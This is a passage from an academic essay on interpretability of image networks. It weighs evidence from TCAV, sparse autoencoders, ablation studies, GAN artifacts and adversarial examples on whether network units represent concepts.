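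Clearer pictures are not necessarily better evidence about meaning. Suppose a unit responds only to a curve that often runs along the top of a bird's wing. A program that has to produce natural images will probably draw the rest of the wing too, and people will call the unit a wing unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence", which we would need to tell whether a unit responds to wings or to a pixel pattern that usually comes with them.

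### Directions for concepts chosen by people

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from a concept and looks for it in the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced it, stresses that the concept doesn't have to be known when the network is trained. A researcher who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras would do the following:

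1. Collect pictures of striped things, and other pictures chosen at random.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations of every unit in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector for "striped".
4. Take photographs of zebras, move their activations slightly along this direction, and see whether the score for "zebra" goes up.

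Freiesleben reports that researchers used this method to find that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women.

The last step makes TCAV more informative than matching alone because it shows that the direction affects the output. But a researcher defines the concept by collecting examples, and Räz objects that a set of examples never fully determines a meaning. In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the direction labelled "basketball" may be a direction for "orange".

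The researcher could narrow down what the direction stands for by adding white basketballs to the examples, and oranges and pumpkins to the pictures without basketballs. If the direction still separates the two sets, "orange" is no longer a good description of it. But it might stand for "ball" instead, so she would also need to add tennis balls to the second set, and then perhaps indoor courts with no ball. Each addition rules out another description, but no finite set of pictures rules out all of them. Räz accepts that TCAV reduces the problem, because there is no limit in principle to the examples people can use.

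One of Räz's two further suggestions is to combine methods. If TCAV and feature visualisation both indicate basketballs, we should be more confident in that interpretation, because the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason. This helps with errors that come from the methods themselves, such as a poor choice of penalty. It helps much less if every basketball in the training data was orange, because both methods may then find an orange ball whichever property the network relies on.

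The other approach is to use artificial pictures in which researchers control and label every property, including those that aren't part of the network's task. Lovering and Pavlick's "daxes" and "blicks" were much like this. Researchers can make shape and colour completely independent in such pictures, and so find out which one a direction varies with. However, the results may not carry over to networks trained on photographs.

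### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now use *sparse autoencoders* to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which TCAV can't do. These are small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. The numbers are called *latents*, and researchers hope each one will be easier to name than a unit.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two steps roughly as

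z = σ(W(e − b) + c) and ê = Dz + b.

Here e is the list of activations, z is the list of latents, and σ is a simple function that sets many latents to zero. The second equation uses the latents to rebuild the activations as ê. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that ê is close to e while few latents are active. Each column of D is a direction across the layer's units, and the latent for that column measures how much of that direction is present.

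In a toy layer with only two units, the activations are (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for snow and (1, 1) for a boat. The first unit looks polysemantic because it responds to both dogs and boats. An autoencoder with three latents could give dogs, snow and boats each their own direction.

In the same case, a photograph of a dog in the snow might also give (1, 1). The autoencoder could describe it correctly with two latents, "dog" and "snow", but it is trained to use few latents, so it favours the single, incorrect latent "boat". The method works well only if the things it has to separate rarely occur together in combinations that can be mistaken for something else.

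Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for language models and now widely apply them to images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers an image encoder, a generator and a model that handles both images and text. It reports that changing latents in the generator could steer its output. The DINOv3 directions that Zhou and colleagues studied came from a close relative of a sparse autoencoder. One direction seemed to respond to heart shapes and another to wings, but the team describes these labels as summaries for the reader, not established facts.

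Naming a latent raises the same questions as naming a unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, warns that a coherent set of top pictures may not show that a latent affects the output. A study of bird photographs shows that such a set may not even show what the latent responds to.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs in which people had already marked hundreds of properties, such as the colour of a wing or the pattern on a breast. They trained autoencoders on the activations of two vision models and found the group of up to three latents that best matched each property. Then they used an image editor to change only one property, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. A group of latents that tracks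 spotted breasts should become active when the spots appear.

Latents that matched a bird property well did not always respond correctly when the property was edited in a picture. For one common type of autoencoder, adding more latents generally improved the match with the bird properties, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra latents were presumably responding to things that usually accompany a property in photographs, as Boge's account would predict. Autoencoders of moderate size did better. Their latents tended to respond in the right direction when the property changed, so the link between latent and property is tighter than a correlation across photographs could show.

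This kind of test comes closer than IoU to separating "spotted breast" from the features that usually appear with it. It still can't separate a spotted breast from the pixel pattern that spots make, because the editor changes both at once.

Klotz and colleagues also compared their measures with others in common use by applying them all to an untrained autoencoder. On one popular measure of how clear a latent's meaning is, the untrained autoencoder scored about the same as the trained ones. Chiaburu and colleagues computed seven measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image dataset, and found that most of the measures were at best moderately correlated with one another.

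One measure tests a label directly. A program describes each part of a picture in words, and a language model proposes a label based on these descriptions and the latent's activations. It then uses the label to predict the latent's activations for other pictures. If the label is good, the predictions should correlate with the real activations.

The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. Even 0.43 is low, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation. The descriptions did contain some information, since shuffling them in one combination reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero. Sixteen volunteers also tried the task with two latents. Most of them recognised the latents as "branches" and "water", but their predictions were less accurate on average than the language model's.

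The low scores may come from describing the latents in words. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that such descriptions leave out much of what is in a picture, so a latent could follow a definite visual pattern and still score badly. That case would be interesting for Boge's thesis, because the latent would have a clear pixel pattern but no good name.

### Units that respond to what is missing

These methods usually look for things whose presence raises a unit's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues show in *What is Missing?* (2026) that some units also depend on things being absent. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation.

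A single negative weight can make a unit depend on something that its top pictures don't show. Suppose one unit responds to the fur of a Border Collie and another to the snout of a different breed, the Leonberger. A unit in the next layer could add the fur unit's activation and subtract the snout unit's. It would then be most active for pictures with collie fur and no Leonberger snout. Researchers who looked only at its top pictures would see collies and call it a collie unit. They would not learn from those pictures that a Leonberger snout lowers the unit's activation.

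To find out whether real networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit in a network's last main layer. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each picture and measured the change in the unit's activation. In a network called VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 with patches chosen because they gave the unit its lowest activations. The fall was similarly steep in a ResNet-50, from 0.18 to 0.03. The random patches show that the drop did not come merely from pasting something into the picture.

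Researchers can find these absences by reversing feature visualisation and looking for the picture that *lowers* the activation most. Hesse and colleagues looked at the pictures with the lowest activations for units that mattered to particular dog breeds, and often found breeds similar to those. They offer this only as a first impression from examples.

Missing half of what a unit does can have practical effects. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every harmless lesion appeared with a coloured patch. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion, but the corrected network still used the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. When the researchers added patches to the photographs of malignant lesions, the network identified only 17% of the lesions as malignant. Also correcting for the absence of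 a patch raised this to 43%.

Labels such as "collie unit" are therefore often incomplete, even when they perfectly fit the pictures that activate the unit most. When a rival breed lowers the unit's activation, the network may have learned only that the two breeds' pixel patterns go with different labels, since training would favour the same negative weight in that case. Someone who believes that units have meanings might still welcome the result, because it resembles knowing that nothing can be both a Border Collie and a Leonberger, and contrasts of this kind are part of the minimal semantic net.

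## What happens when labelled units are switched off or on

Network dissection would label a unit that closely matches snow as a snow unit, even if the unit had no effect on the network's answers. Later layers multiply the unit's activation by learned weights, and if those weights were all close to zero, the network would give the same answers without the unit.

A unit fails the second of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept if removing it would not change the prediction. Researchers usually test this by ablation. They set the unit's activation to zero at every position and run the network on the same photographs again, so any difference in the labels is an effect of the unit.

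### Removing units from a classifier

Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in turn and measured how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from all other scenes in the training photographs. They ranked the units by this damage, then removed the top 4 or the top 20 together and tested the network on held-out photographs.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
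|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The first column of results is balanced accuracy. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. By the same reasoning, it recognises about 28% of them without the top 4 units and 7% without the top 20.

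The figures in the second column hardly change because ski resorts are only one of the 365 scene categories. Even if the network failed on every ski resort image, its accuracy over all scenes would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 0.7, so the 20 units must also have helped with some other scenes, as you would expect from units for snow and trees.

The last row shows that the 20 units alone are nearly enough to pick out ski resorts, though the network can then do little else. Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment for every scene. Removing each scene's 20 most important units reduced average balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

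The researchers chose the units by how much damage their removal caused, so the damage itself is unsurprising. The labels are more informative because they played no part in the ranking. Dissection had labelled the top four units "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". If the labels were accidental, an unrelated label such as "sink" would have been just as likely to appear. Units that were important for many scenes also tended to match their labels better than units important for one scene or none.

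### Why other experiments found small effects

Freiesleben found the ablation results he reviewed unimpressive. He reports that removing units had little effect on overall performance and reduced performance on particular classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in a ResNet would probably do little harm.

His figures come from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, and describe the effect of removing *one* unit at a time. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The most extreme case was a waterfall unit, whose removal lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

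Zhou and colleagues also removed sets of units. For each scene, they kept adding the unit whose removal most further reduced performance on that scene. Removing five units lowered performance by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Freiesleben's inference from one unit to 37 is therefore weak. Its conclusion could still be right about airplanes, because Zhou and colleagues chose units by how much damage their removal did, not by a shared label.

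Switching off a single unit can have little effect because other units carry the same information. For example, two snow units might both be at 1 when a photograph shows snow, and a later unit might become active whenever their sum is above 0.5. The later unit would still become active if either snow unit were removed, but not if both were. According to *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), real networks store some features redundantly in several units.

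The number of spare units depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of the units at each training step. Removing any one unit from the trained network then harmed its recognition of individual scenes much less. This network's overall accuracy was only 2% lower, so a network can do nearly as well while depending less on particular units.

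A more serious challenge came from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who asked whether units that favour one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>),

where μ<sub>max</sub> is its average activation for the class it favours and μ<sub>rest</sub> its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

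A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it caused. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

They had removed single units and measured the loss over all classes. Zhou and colleagues found the same thing when they measured overall accuracy. But when they looked at the class whose accuracy fell most, removing more selective units did more damage. Removing a unit that matters only for waterfalls can't much change an average over 365 scene classes.

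| Experiment | What they removed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | One unit | Loss over all classes | Selective units mattered no more than others |
| Zhou and colleagues | One unit | Accuracy over all classes | Fell by less than 1 point |
| Zhou and colleagues | One unit | Accuracy on the worst-hit class | Fell by up to 50 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ten units chosen for one class | Accuracy on that class | Fell by more than 40 points on average |
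| Bau and colleagues | Twenty units chosen for one class | Balanced accuracy on that class | Fell to 53.0% on average |

This reconciles most of the results, but probably not all of them. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so removing a unit that was essential for one of them could lower overall accuracy by as much as ten points, which averaging would not hide. Morcos and colleagues traced most of the negative correlation to the early layers and found no relationship in later layers, where researchers usually look for units with meanings. Spare units may be part of the explanation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when another team removed several units together.

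Class selectivity is also different from matching a concept. A snow unit should be active for ski slopes, glaciers and igloos as well as ski resorts, so it may not be very selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features, and that their results may not apply to it.

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on the unit, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. The damage therefore doesn't show that the network *needed* to learn such a unit, and another network could do the same job without one. Ablating larger sets of units doesn't remove this limit.

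### Trees and doors in generated pictures

In a generator, the effect of a unit appears in the picture itself. For their 2018 study, Bau and colleagues made two versions of each generated picture. In one, they forced a set of units to zero. In the other, they forced the same units to a high value, which for doors was the average activation at places where the generator had drawn a door. A segmentation program then marked the doors in both versions. They defined the *average causal effect* of a set of units U on a kind of object c as

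δ<sub>U→c</sub> = E[s<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>on</sub>)] − E[s<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>off</sub>)],

where x<sub>on</sub> and x<sub>off</sub> are the two versions, s<sub>c</sub> is 1 where the program finds c and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many pictures and positions. For example, if the program found trees in 12% of positions with the units on and 2% with them off, the effect would be 0.10. To make common and rare objects comparable, the researchers divided by the share of the picture that the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 5%, the result is 2.

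The researchers wanted the 20 units with the largest effect, but there are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. So they gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it. They gradually adjusted all the settings to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept most of them low, and then selected the 20 units with the highest settings.

In generated conference rooms, switching off one set of 20 units erased most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Switching off 20 units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that a conference room is defined by its chairs, so the generator never learned to leave them out. Another possible reason is that 20 units were too few. One layer of their dining-room generator had 31 units that matched tables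 or parts of tables, and if the conference-room generator was similar, switching off 20 would have left some table units working.

In a generator of church pictures, Bau and colleagues later switched off the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers took this as a strong sign that the generator models the structure of a scene and not just "visible pixel patterns". But a generated picture has no real wall behind the tree to check the result against. The generator may have already represented the hidden wall, as they suggest, or the later layers may have filled the gap with whatever usually appears next to the visible parts of a church, which would require only correlations between neighbouring patterns.

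Bau and colleagues set the same 20 door units to the same values at different places in the church pictures. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, style and material suited the building. It worked best where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. They found that the change affected the generator's later layers less near trees and sky than near buildings, but they could not say how those layers suppressed it.

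The door units therefore don't add a fixed pattern of pixels to the picture. This counts against the simplest pixel explanation, in which each unit has one pattern. The result is consistent with an explanation that includes correlations between a pattern and its surroundings, because the photographs the generator learned from had doors in walls and none in the sky.

### Does the damage show what a unit means?

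Boge can accept all of these results. The snow unit's activations and the weights after it are the same whether it means "snow" or only responds to pixel patterns typical of snow, so on either reading, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising ski resorts by the same amount.

Ablation can still help to choose between more specific descriptions if we look at which classes the network recognises less well. Removing the waterfall unit hurt recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Hot springs seldom have waterfalls, but all three tend to have white spray or steam, so "white spray" may be a better description than "waterfall". Another of Zhou and colleagues' units seemed to respond to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except printed lettering. In both cases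 the affected classes suggest that the unit responds to something visible and fairly simple, which fits Boge's view, though lettering is hard to define as a pixel pattern without mentioning letters.

There is also some doubt about how to switch a unit off, and the choice affects the unit's measured importance. Zero is a natural choice for a network like VGG-16, where units are often at zero anyway. The alternative is to hold the unit at its average activation, but Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage. A constant faint signal of snow in every photograph may disrupt the later layers more than no signal.

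Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are unreliable. They object that setting activations to zero may not remove the whole concept, may disturb other concepts, and can produce combinations of activations that no real picture would cause. A network's behaviour on such combinations may reveal little about how it handles photographs.

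This objection applies much more strongly to some ablations than to others. Many photographs leave the snow unit inactive, so setting it to zero is a mild change. Probably no photograph leaves 492 of 512 units inactive, so the network's 77.7% score with only 20 units deserves less weight than the damage from removing 4. The random removals also weaken the objection. If damage came mainly from unnatural activations, removing ten units at random should have done harm too, but it did almost none.

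### How many explanations fit one network?

Researchers can also replace a unit's activation with its activation on another photograph, which avoids some of the problems with setting it to zero. Suppose we think a network first detects whether there is snow, then whether there is a mountain, and outputs "ski resort" if it detects both. We run it on a photograph of a snowy mountain, but replace the activations that supposedly represent snow with those from a photograph of a green mountain. If our explanation is right, the output should no longer be "ski resort". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

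Before swapping anything, we have to say which activations represent snow. They might be one unit, a direction, or something more complicated that we can find only by translating all the activations into a new list of numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched to almost any network that also gives them. Roughly, if a layer contains all the information about the input, the translation itself can carry out the algorithm's steps and then produce activations that lead to the required answer.

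The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can produce every possible answer. The first assumption may well fail for image classifiers, whose layers can discard information that doesn't help predict the label. But Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in experiments with language models. They tested an algorithm for working out who receives something in sentences that name two people and then end with words like "Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm passed essentially every swap in untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

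Linear translations, which look for directions, did not have this problem. When the researchers allowed only these, the algorithm came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model. Ablating named units is safer still because it involves no translation, so Bau and colleagues' result for the snow unit could not have come from a clever choice of translation.

Even without elaborate translations, several explanations may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on the equivalent of the two-pixel task, where the answer is 1 if two inputs differ. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible part. They found 85 different parts that solved the task perfectly on their own. On average, each part could be read in about 536 ways as a combination of logical steps such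 as "and" and "or". Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network and fell when it had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked.

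In the ski resort classifier, 20 units nearly suffice by themselves, but this doesn't show that they are the only such set. Bau and colleagues also tested the other 492 units together. These scored barely above chance, so the network had no complete spare set separate from the first 20.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if an explanation is unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts what the network does and lets us control it. They compare this to mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Unlike their rival explanations, the two readings of the snow unit give the same account of which units do what. Both readings would therefore remain possible even if researchers found a way to single out one correct account of the computation.

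### Are explanations in terms of concepts faithful?

Many tools for explaining image networks give the user a short list of concepts for each label, with a number for how important each one is. Such an explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network actually computes. Kumar and Ahuja propose a simple check, which is to multiply each concept's score for a picture by its stated importance, add up the results, and see whether the totals match the network's own scores for all the labels. They turn both sets of scores into probabilities and measure the error as

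½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − p̂<sub>i</sub>|,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the network's probability for label i and p̂<sub>i</sub> is the one from the explanation. The error is the share of the probability that the explanation puts on the wrong labels.

They first tested the measure on explanations of known quality. It gave an error of 0 when the "explanation" was the network's own final weights, and 0.883 when the concepts and their importance were random. Two older measures failed this test, and one of them gave a perfect score even when the importance numbers were random.

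Kumar and Ahuja then checked seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classified objects, with five concepts per label, and found that none was faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195, and three of the seven did about as badly as random explanations or worse. Another method matched the network's top label for 98.9% of pictures but had an error of 0.628, so comparing only top labels would not have revealed the problem.

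The test is rather strict. Most of the methods find a label's concepts using only pictures with that label, but the test applies those concepts to every picture. Five concepts are also very few, although some methods hardly improved with more. The test covers only the network's final layer, where a weighted sum is the right form of explanation. Still, users see only the concepts and their importance numbers, and for most of these methods, summing the concepts weighted by importance doesn't reproduce what the network does.

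Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the problem by building the concepts into the network. They put a sparse autoencoder between two layers, so that everything after it uses only the autoencoder's latents. They also restrict the layers to operations that can be written as a weighted sum for any given picture. The latents' contributions then add up exactly to the score for each label. In one example, a latent called "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

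That figure is exact, but people chose the label "yellow" after looking at pictures. The latent supplies 4.3% of the score even if it responds only to large, smooth, yellow areas or to the shade of paint on school buses.

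## Whether a network's mistakes show that it lacks concepts

Boge looks at networks' mistakes because correct answers don't settle whether a unit has a meaning. He thinks the kinds of mistakes a network makes show that the meanings we see in it are an illusion. He has two arguments for this, one about faults in generated pictures and one about adversarial examples.

### Smudges in generated pictures

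In 2018, Bau and colleagues found that some of a generator's units caused the same unnatural marks in many different pictures. To find these units, they looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000 generated, that most activated each unit. They picked out 20 faulty units from the 512 in one layer in about ten minutes. When they set all 20 to zero, the marks disappeared and the rest of each picture stayed the same.

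They measured the improvement with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. They also asked people whether the altered picture looked more realistic than the original.

| | FID | People who preferred the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – |
| 20 faulty units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
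| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off units doesn't remove every fault, though. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled 41% of generated bedrooms and 17% of generated churches as faulty. They trained a classifier to recognise the faults, used it to mark where each fault was, and looked for units that were active in the same places. Switching off the 20 best-matching units in one layer of a church generator removed a strange shadow but not a hole in a wall or a patch of wrong texture.

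The 20 units did not include all of those that caused the texture fault. The fault disappeared when the researchers chose 15 units by hand to switch off. But switching off more and more units is no solution, because a stain in one picture shrank only as the trees and the church got worse. The researchers' best method weakened a fifth of the units in each of several layers instead of switching them off. People then judged nearly all of the faulty bedroom pictures to be better than before, and 47% to be normal.

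### The argument from artifacts

Boge uses the 2018 result to argue that the generator has no concept of a bed. He describes the typical faults, or artifacts, as vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges, and takes bedrooms as his example. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the generator's units produce smudges, just as others produce beds.
2. Smudges are as meaningful to the generator as beds are.
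3. If its units had meanings, its semantic net would have to connect beds with smudges, which is implausible.
4. Learned correlations between pixel patterns explain its pictures equally well.
5. So its units, including the ones for beds, have no meanings.

A person would probably never learn to connect beds with smudges, but Boge suggests that a generator might, because faint smudges hidden under other patterns could regularly appear with beds in the training photographs. He also points out that Bau and colleagues fixed the generator by disabling units, without teaching it anything.

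The first premise is well supported, since switching off the 20 units removed the marks. The other premises are more doubtful.

### Are beds and smudges connected?

The generator treats beds and smudges alike in the sense that the units for both are in the same layer, and the later layers turn the activations of both into pixels. But this would be true of anything in the picture. If a man with a tremor draws a bed, the same muscles produce both the bed and the shakiness of its lines. We wouldn't conclude that shakiness is as meaningful to him as beds are, or that his concept of a bed includes it.

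Boge needs a closer connection between beds and smudges, and the repair doesn't rule one out. Beds survive the removal of smudges, which shows that the generator doesn't need the smudge units to make the rest of the picture. But it could still be more likely to produce a smudge when it produces a bed. Similarly, you can draw a bed without a pillow even though you know that beds usually have pillows, and being able to separate the two is part of having both concepts.

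Researchers could test this by switching off the bed units and counting the smudges. They could also force the smudge units on in different places, as they did with the door units, which produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. If the smudge units produced smudges anywhere, the generator would be handling smudges quite differently from objects. If they worked only near beds, Boge's second premise would be much more plausible.

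Some of the 2021 results are more favourable to Boge. Tousi and colleagues found units whose top pictures had no clear theme, and when they switched off more units, the trees deteriorated along with the stain. This suggests that some units contribute both to objects and to faults, in which case neither "tree" nor "stain" is a good label for them. But it gives no reason to doubt the labels of units that can be separated cleanly.

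A simpler explanation for the smudges is that training never removed them. Tousi and colleagues studied a generator of faces and found that the second network, which the generator is trained to fool, gave overlapping scores to normal and faulty pictures. If a fault barely changes the score, training does little to stop the generator from producing it. We could then explain the smudges without supposing that the generator had learned to associate them with beds.

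Boge might do better with other faults. The 2021 study also counted a picture as faulty if the walls of a bedroom didn't meet, if a pattern ran across the edge of an object, or if a church was transparent. Anyone with the concept "wall" knows that you can't normally see through one. A generator that draws transparent walls seems to lack that connection, and by Boge's definition of a functional concept proxy, we should look for missing connections. A smudge is evidence of at most an extra connection, and people have those too. Someone who was once ill in a hotel may connect hotels with nausea and still have the concept "hotel".

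### Could "smudge" be a concept of the network's own?

Someone who thinks networks have concepts could accept that the generator connects beds with smudges, but reply that "greyish-violet smudge" is one of its concepts. Boge considers this reply and says it uses the word "concept" too broadly. Theories of concepts identify them by their meanings and their connections to other meaningful representations, and we posit concepts because they explain something.

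He is probably right about the smudges. The generator would meet Newen and Bartels's criteria for having a concept of smudges only if it represented them as one kind of mark among others, and nothing suggests that it does. A concept of smudges also doesn't help explain anything the generator does well.

But another unit found by Bau and colleagues shows that an odd connection can be reasonable. In a generator of living rooms, this unit consistently produced white bars along the top and bottom of the picture. Such bars, called letterboxing, appear when someone fits a wide picture into a narrower frame. The segmentation program had no label for them, though people recognised them easily.

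White bars are as unrelated to living rooms as smudges are to beds. But a person who learned about living rooms only from these photographs might well learn, correctly, that some photographs of living rooms have white bars. The generator has to produce pictures that look like its training photographs, so it has to deal with the properties of photographs as well as those of rooms. An explanation that mentions letterboxing also seems sensible. So a connection between an object and a mark on the picture doesn't show that the units are meaningless, since their meanings may concern pictures.

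Whether a smudge is like a letterbox depends partly on whether smudges occur in the training photographs. Boge suggests that they do but are invisible. This is a guess, though researchers could check it by looking for the pattern in real photographs of bedrooms.

Even if the smudge units mean nothing, the bed units might still mean something. Boge connects the two by saying that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, it is doubtful "whether anything is meaningful for it at all". This works only if smudges and beds are equally meaningful to the network, which is the premise with the least evidence. Without it, the argument depends entirely on the claim that pixel correlations explain the pictures as well as meanings do. That claim would count against meanings even in a generator that never produced a smudge, so the smudges add nothing to it.

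### From a generator to a classifier

A classifier doesn't produce pictures, so the nearest equivalent to a smudge would be a hidden unit that responds to a meaningless mark and affects the label. Boge imagines such a case in particle physics, where researchers often train classifiers on simulated collisions. A simulation can leave subtle artifacts in its data, and if these happened to correlate with a certain kind of particle, a classifier could learn to use them.

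This is plausible, and classifiers have certainly learned to rely on irrelevant marks, such as the coloured patches in the photographs of skin lesions. But that failure differs from the generator's smudges. The patches predicted the label in the training data, so relying on them helped the classifier there, whereas the smudges made the generator worse at the task it was trained for.

A generator has to fill in every pixel, including those that don't depict anything in particular, while a classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help with the label. We should therefore expect a generator to have units for meaningless marks whether or not its other units have meanings. Finding many such units in a classifier would be more surprising, and better evidence for Boge. The result about smudges doesn't show whether classifiers have them, so he needs a separate argument.

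### The panda and the gibbon

For classifiers, Boge turns to adversarial examples. He calls this evidence more direct than the smudges, though perhaps also weaker. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed every pixel value by a tiny amount. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

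Their method takes a single step. If x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss, the change to the picture is

η = ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> J gives how the loss would change with a small increase in each number in the picture. The attack uses only the sign of each change. It raises a number by ε if an increase would raise the loss, and lowers it by ε if an increase would reduce the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

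Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose part of a network multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, the attack changes the total by εmn. With 150,528 numbers, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total changes by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by only about 0.03.

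Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against part of this explanation. If the network behaved like a simple sum around the original picture, the altered picture would fall in the same linear region of the function as the original. In practice it did not, and the function bent more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is therefore at best a rough account of why the attack works.

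Goodfellow and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about concepts long before Boge. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints, and said that classifiers are not learning "the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) also cites adversarial examples as one reason to doubt that networks learn the concepts people have.

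### The police officer

Boge asks us to imagine a criminal on the run who gets past a police officer by putting on a little make-up. It would be odd to explain this by saying the officer has alien concepts. We would be more likely to wonder whether something was wrong with him. Boge thinks we should be equally reluctant to say that a fooled classifier has concepts unlike ours. In his view, its units had come to correlate with certain pixel patterns, and altering the image destroyed the correlation even though it still looked much the same to us.

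He gives a similar example about the parrot Alex. Suppose Alex had seen only perfect circles and correctly called a yellow ellipse round, but then failed when someone made the ellipse slightly longer and a darker yellow. We would conclude that Alex had only learned to group certain stimuli together, which isn't enough to have the concept "round".

The comparison with the officer leaves out how the attacker chooses the changes. The criminal puts on whatever make-up he likes, whereas a gradient attacker uses the network's parameters to calculate how to change each of its thousands of inputs. For the cases to be alike, the criminal would have to calculate his make-up from a complete model of the officer's brain, and nobody knows how much he would need then.

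*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes a real case that is closer to Boge's story. Researchers printed a pattern on a pair of glasses, and a face-recognition network then identified a 40-year-old man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Here too, the researchers had calculated the pattern from the network's parameters. But people can see the glasses clearly and aren't fooled by them.

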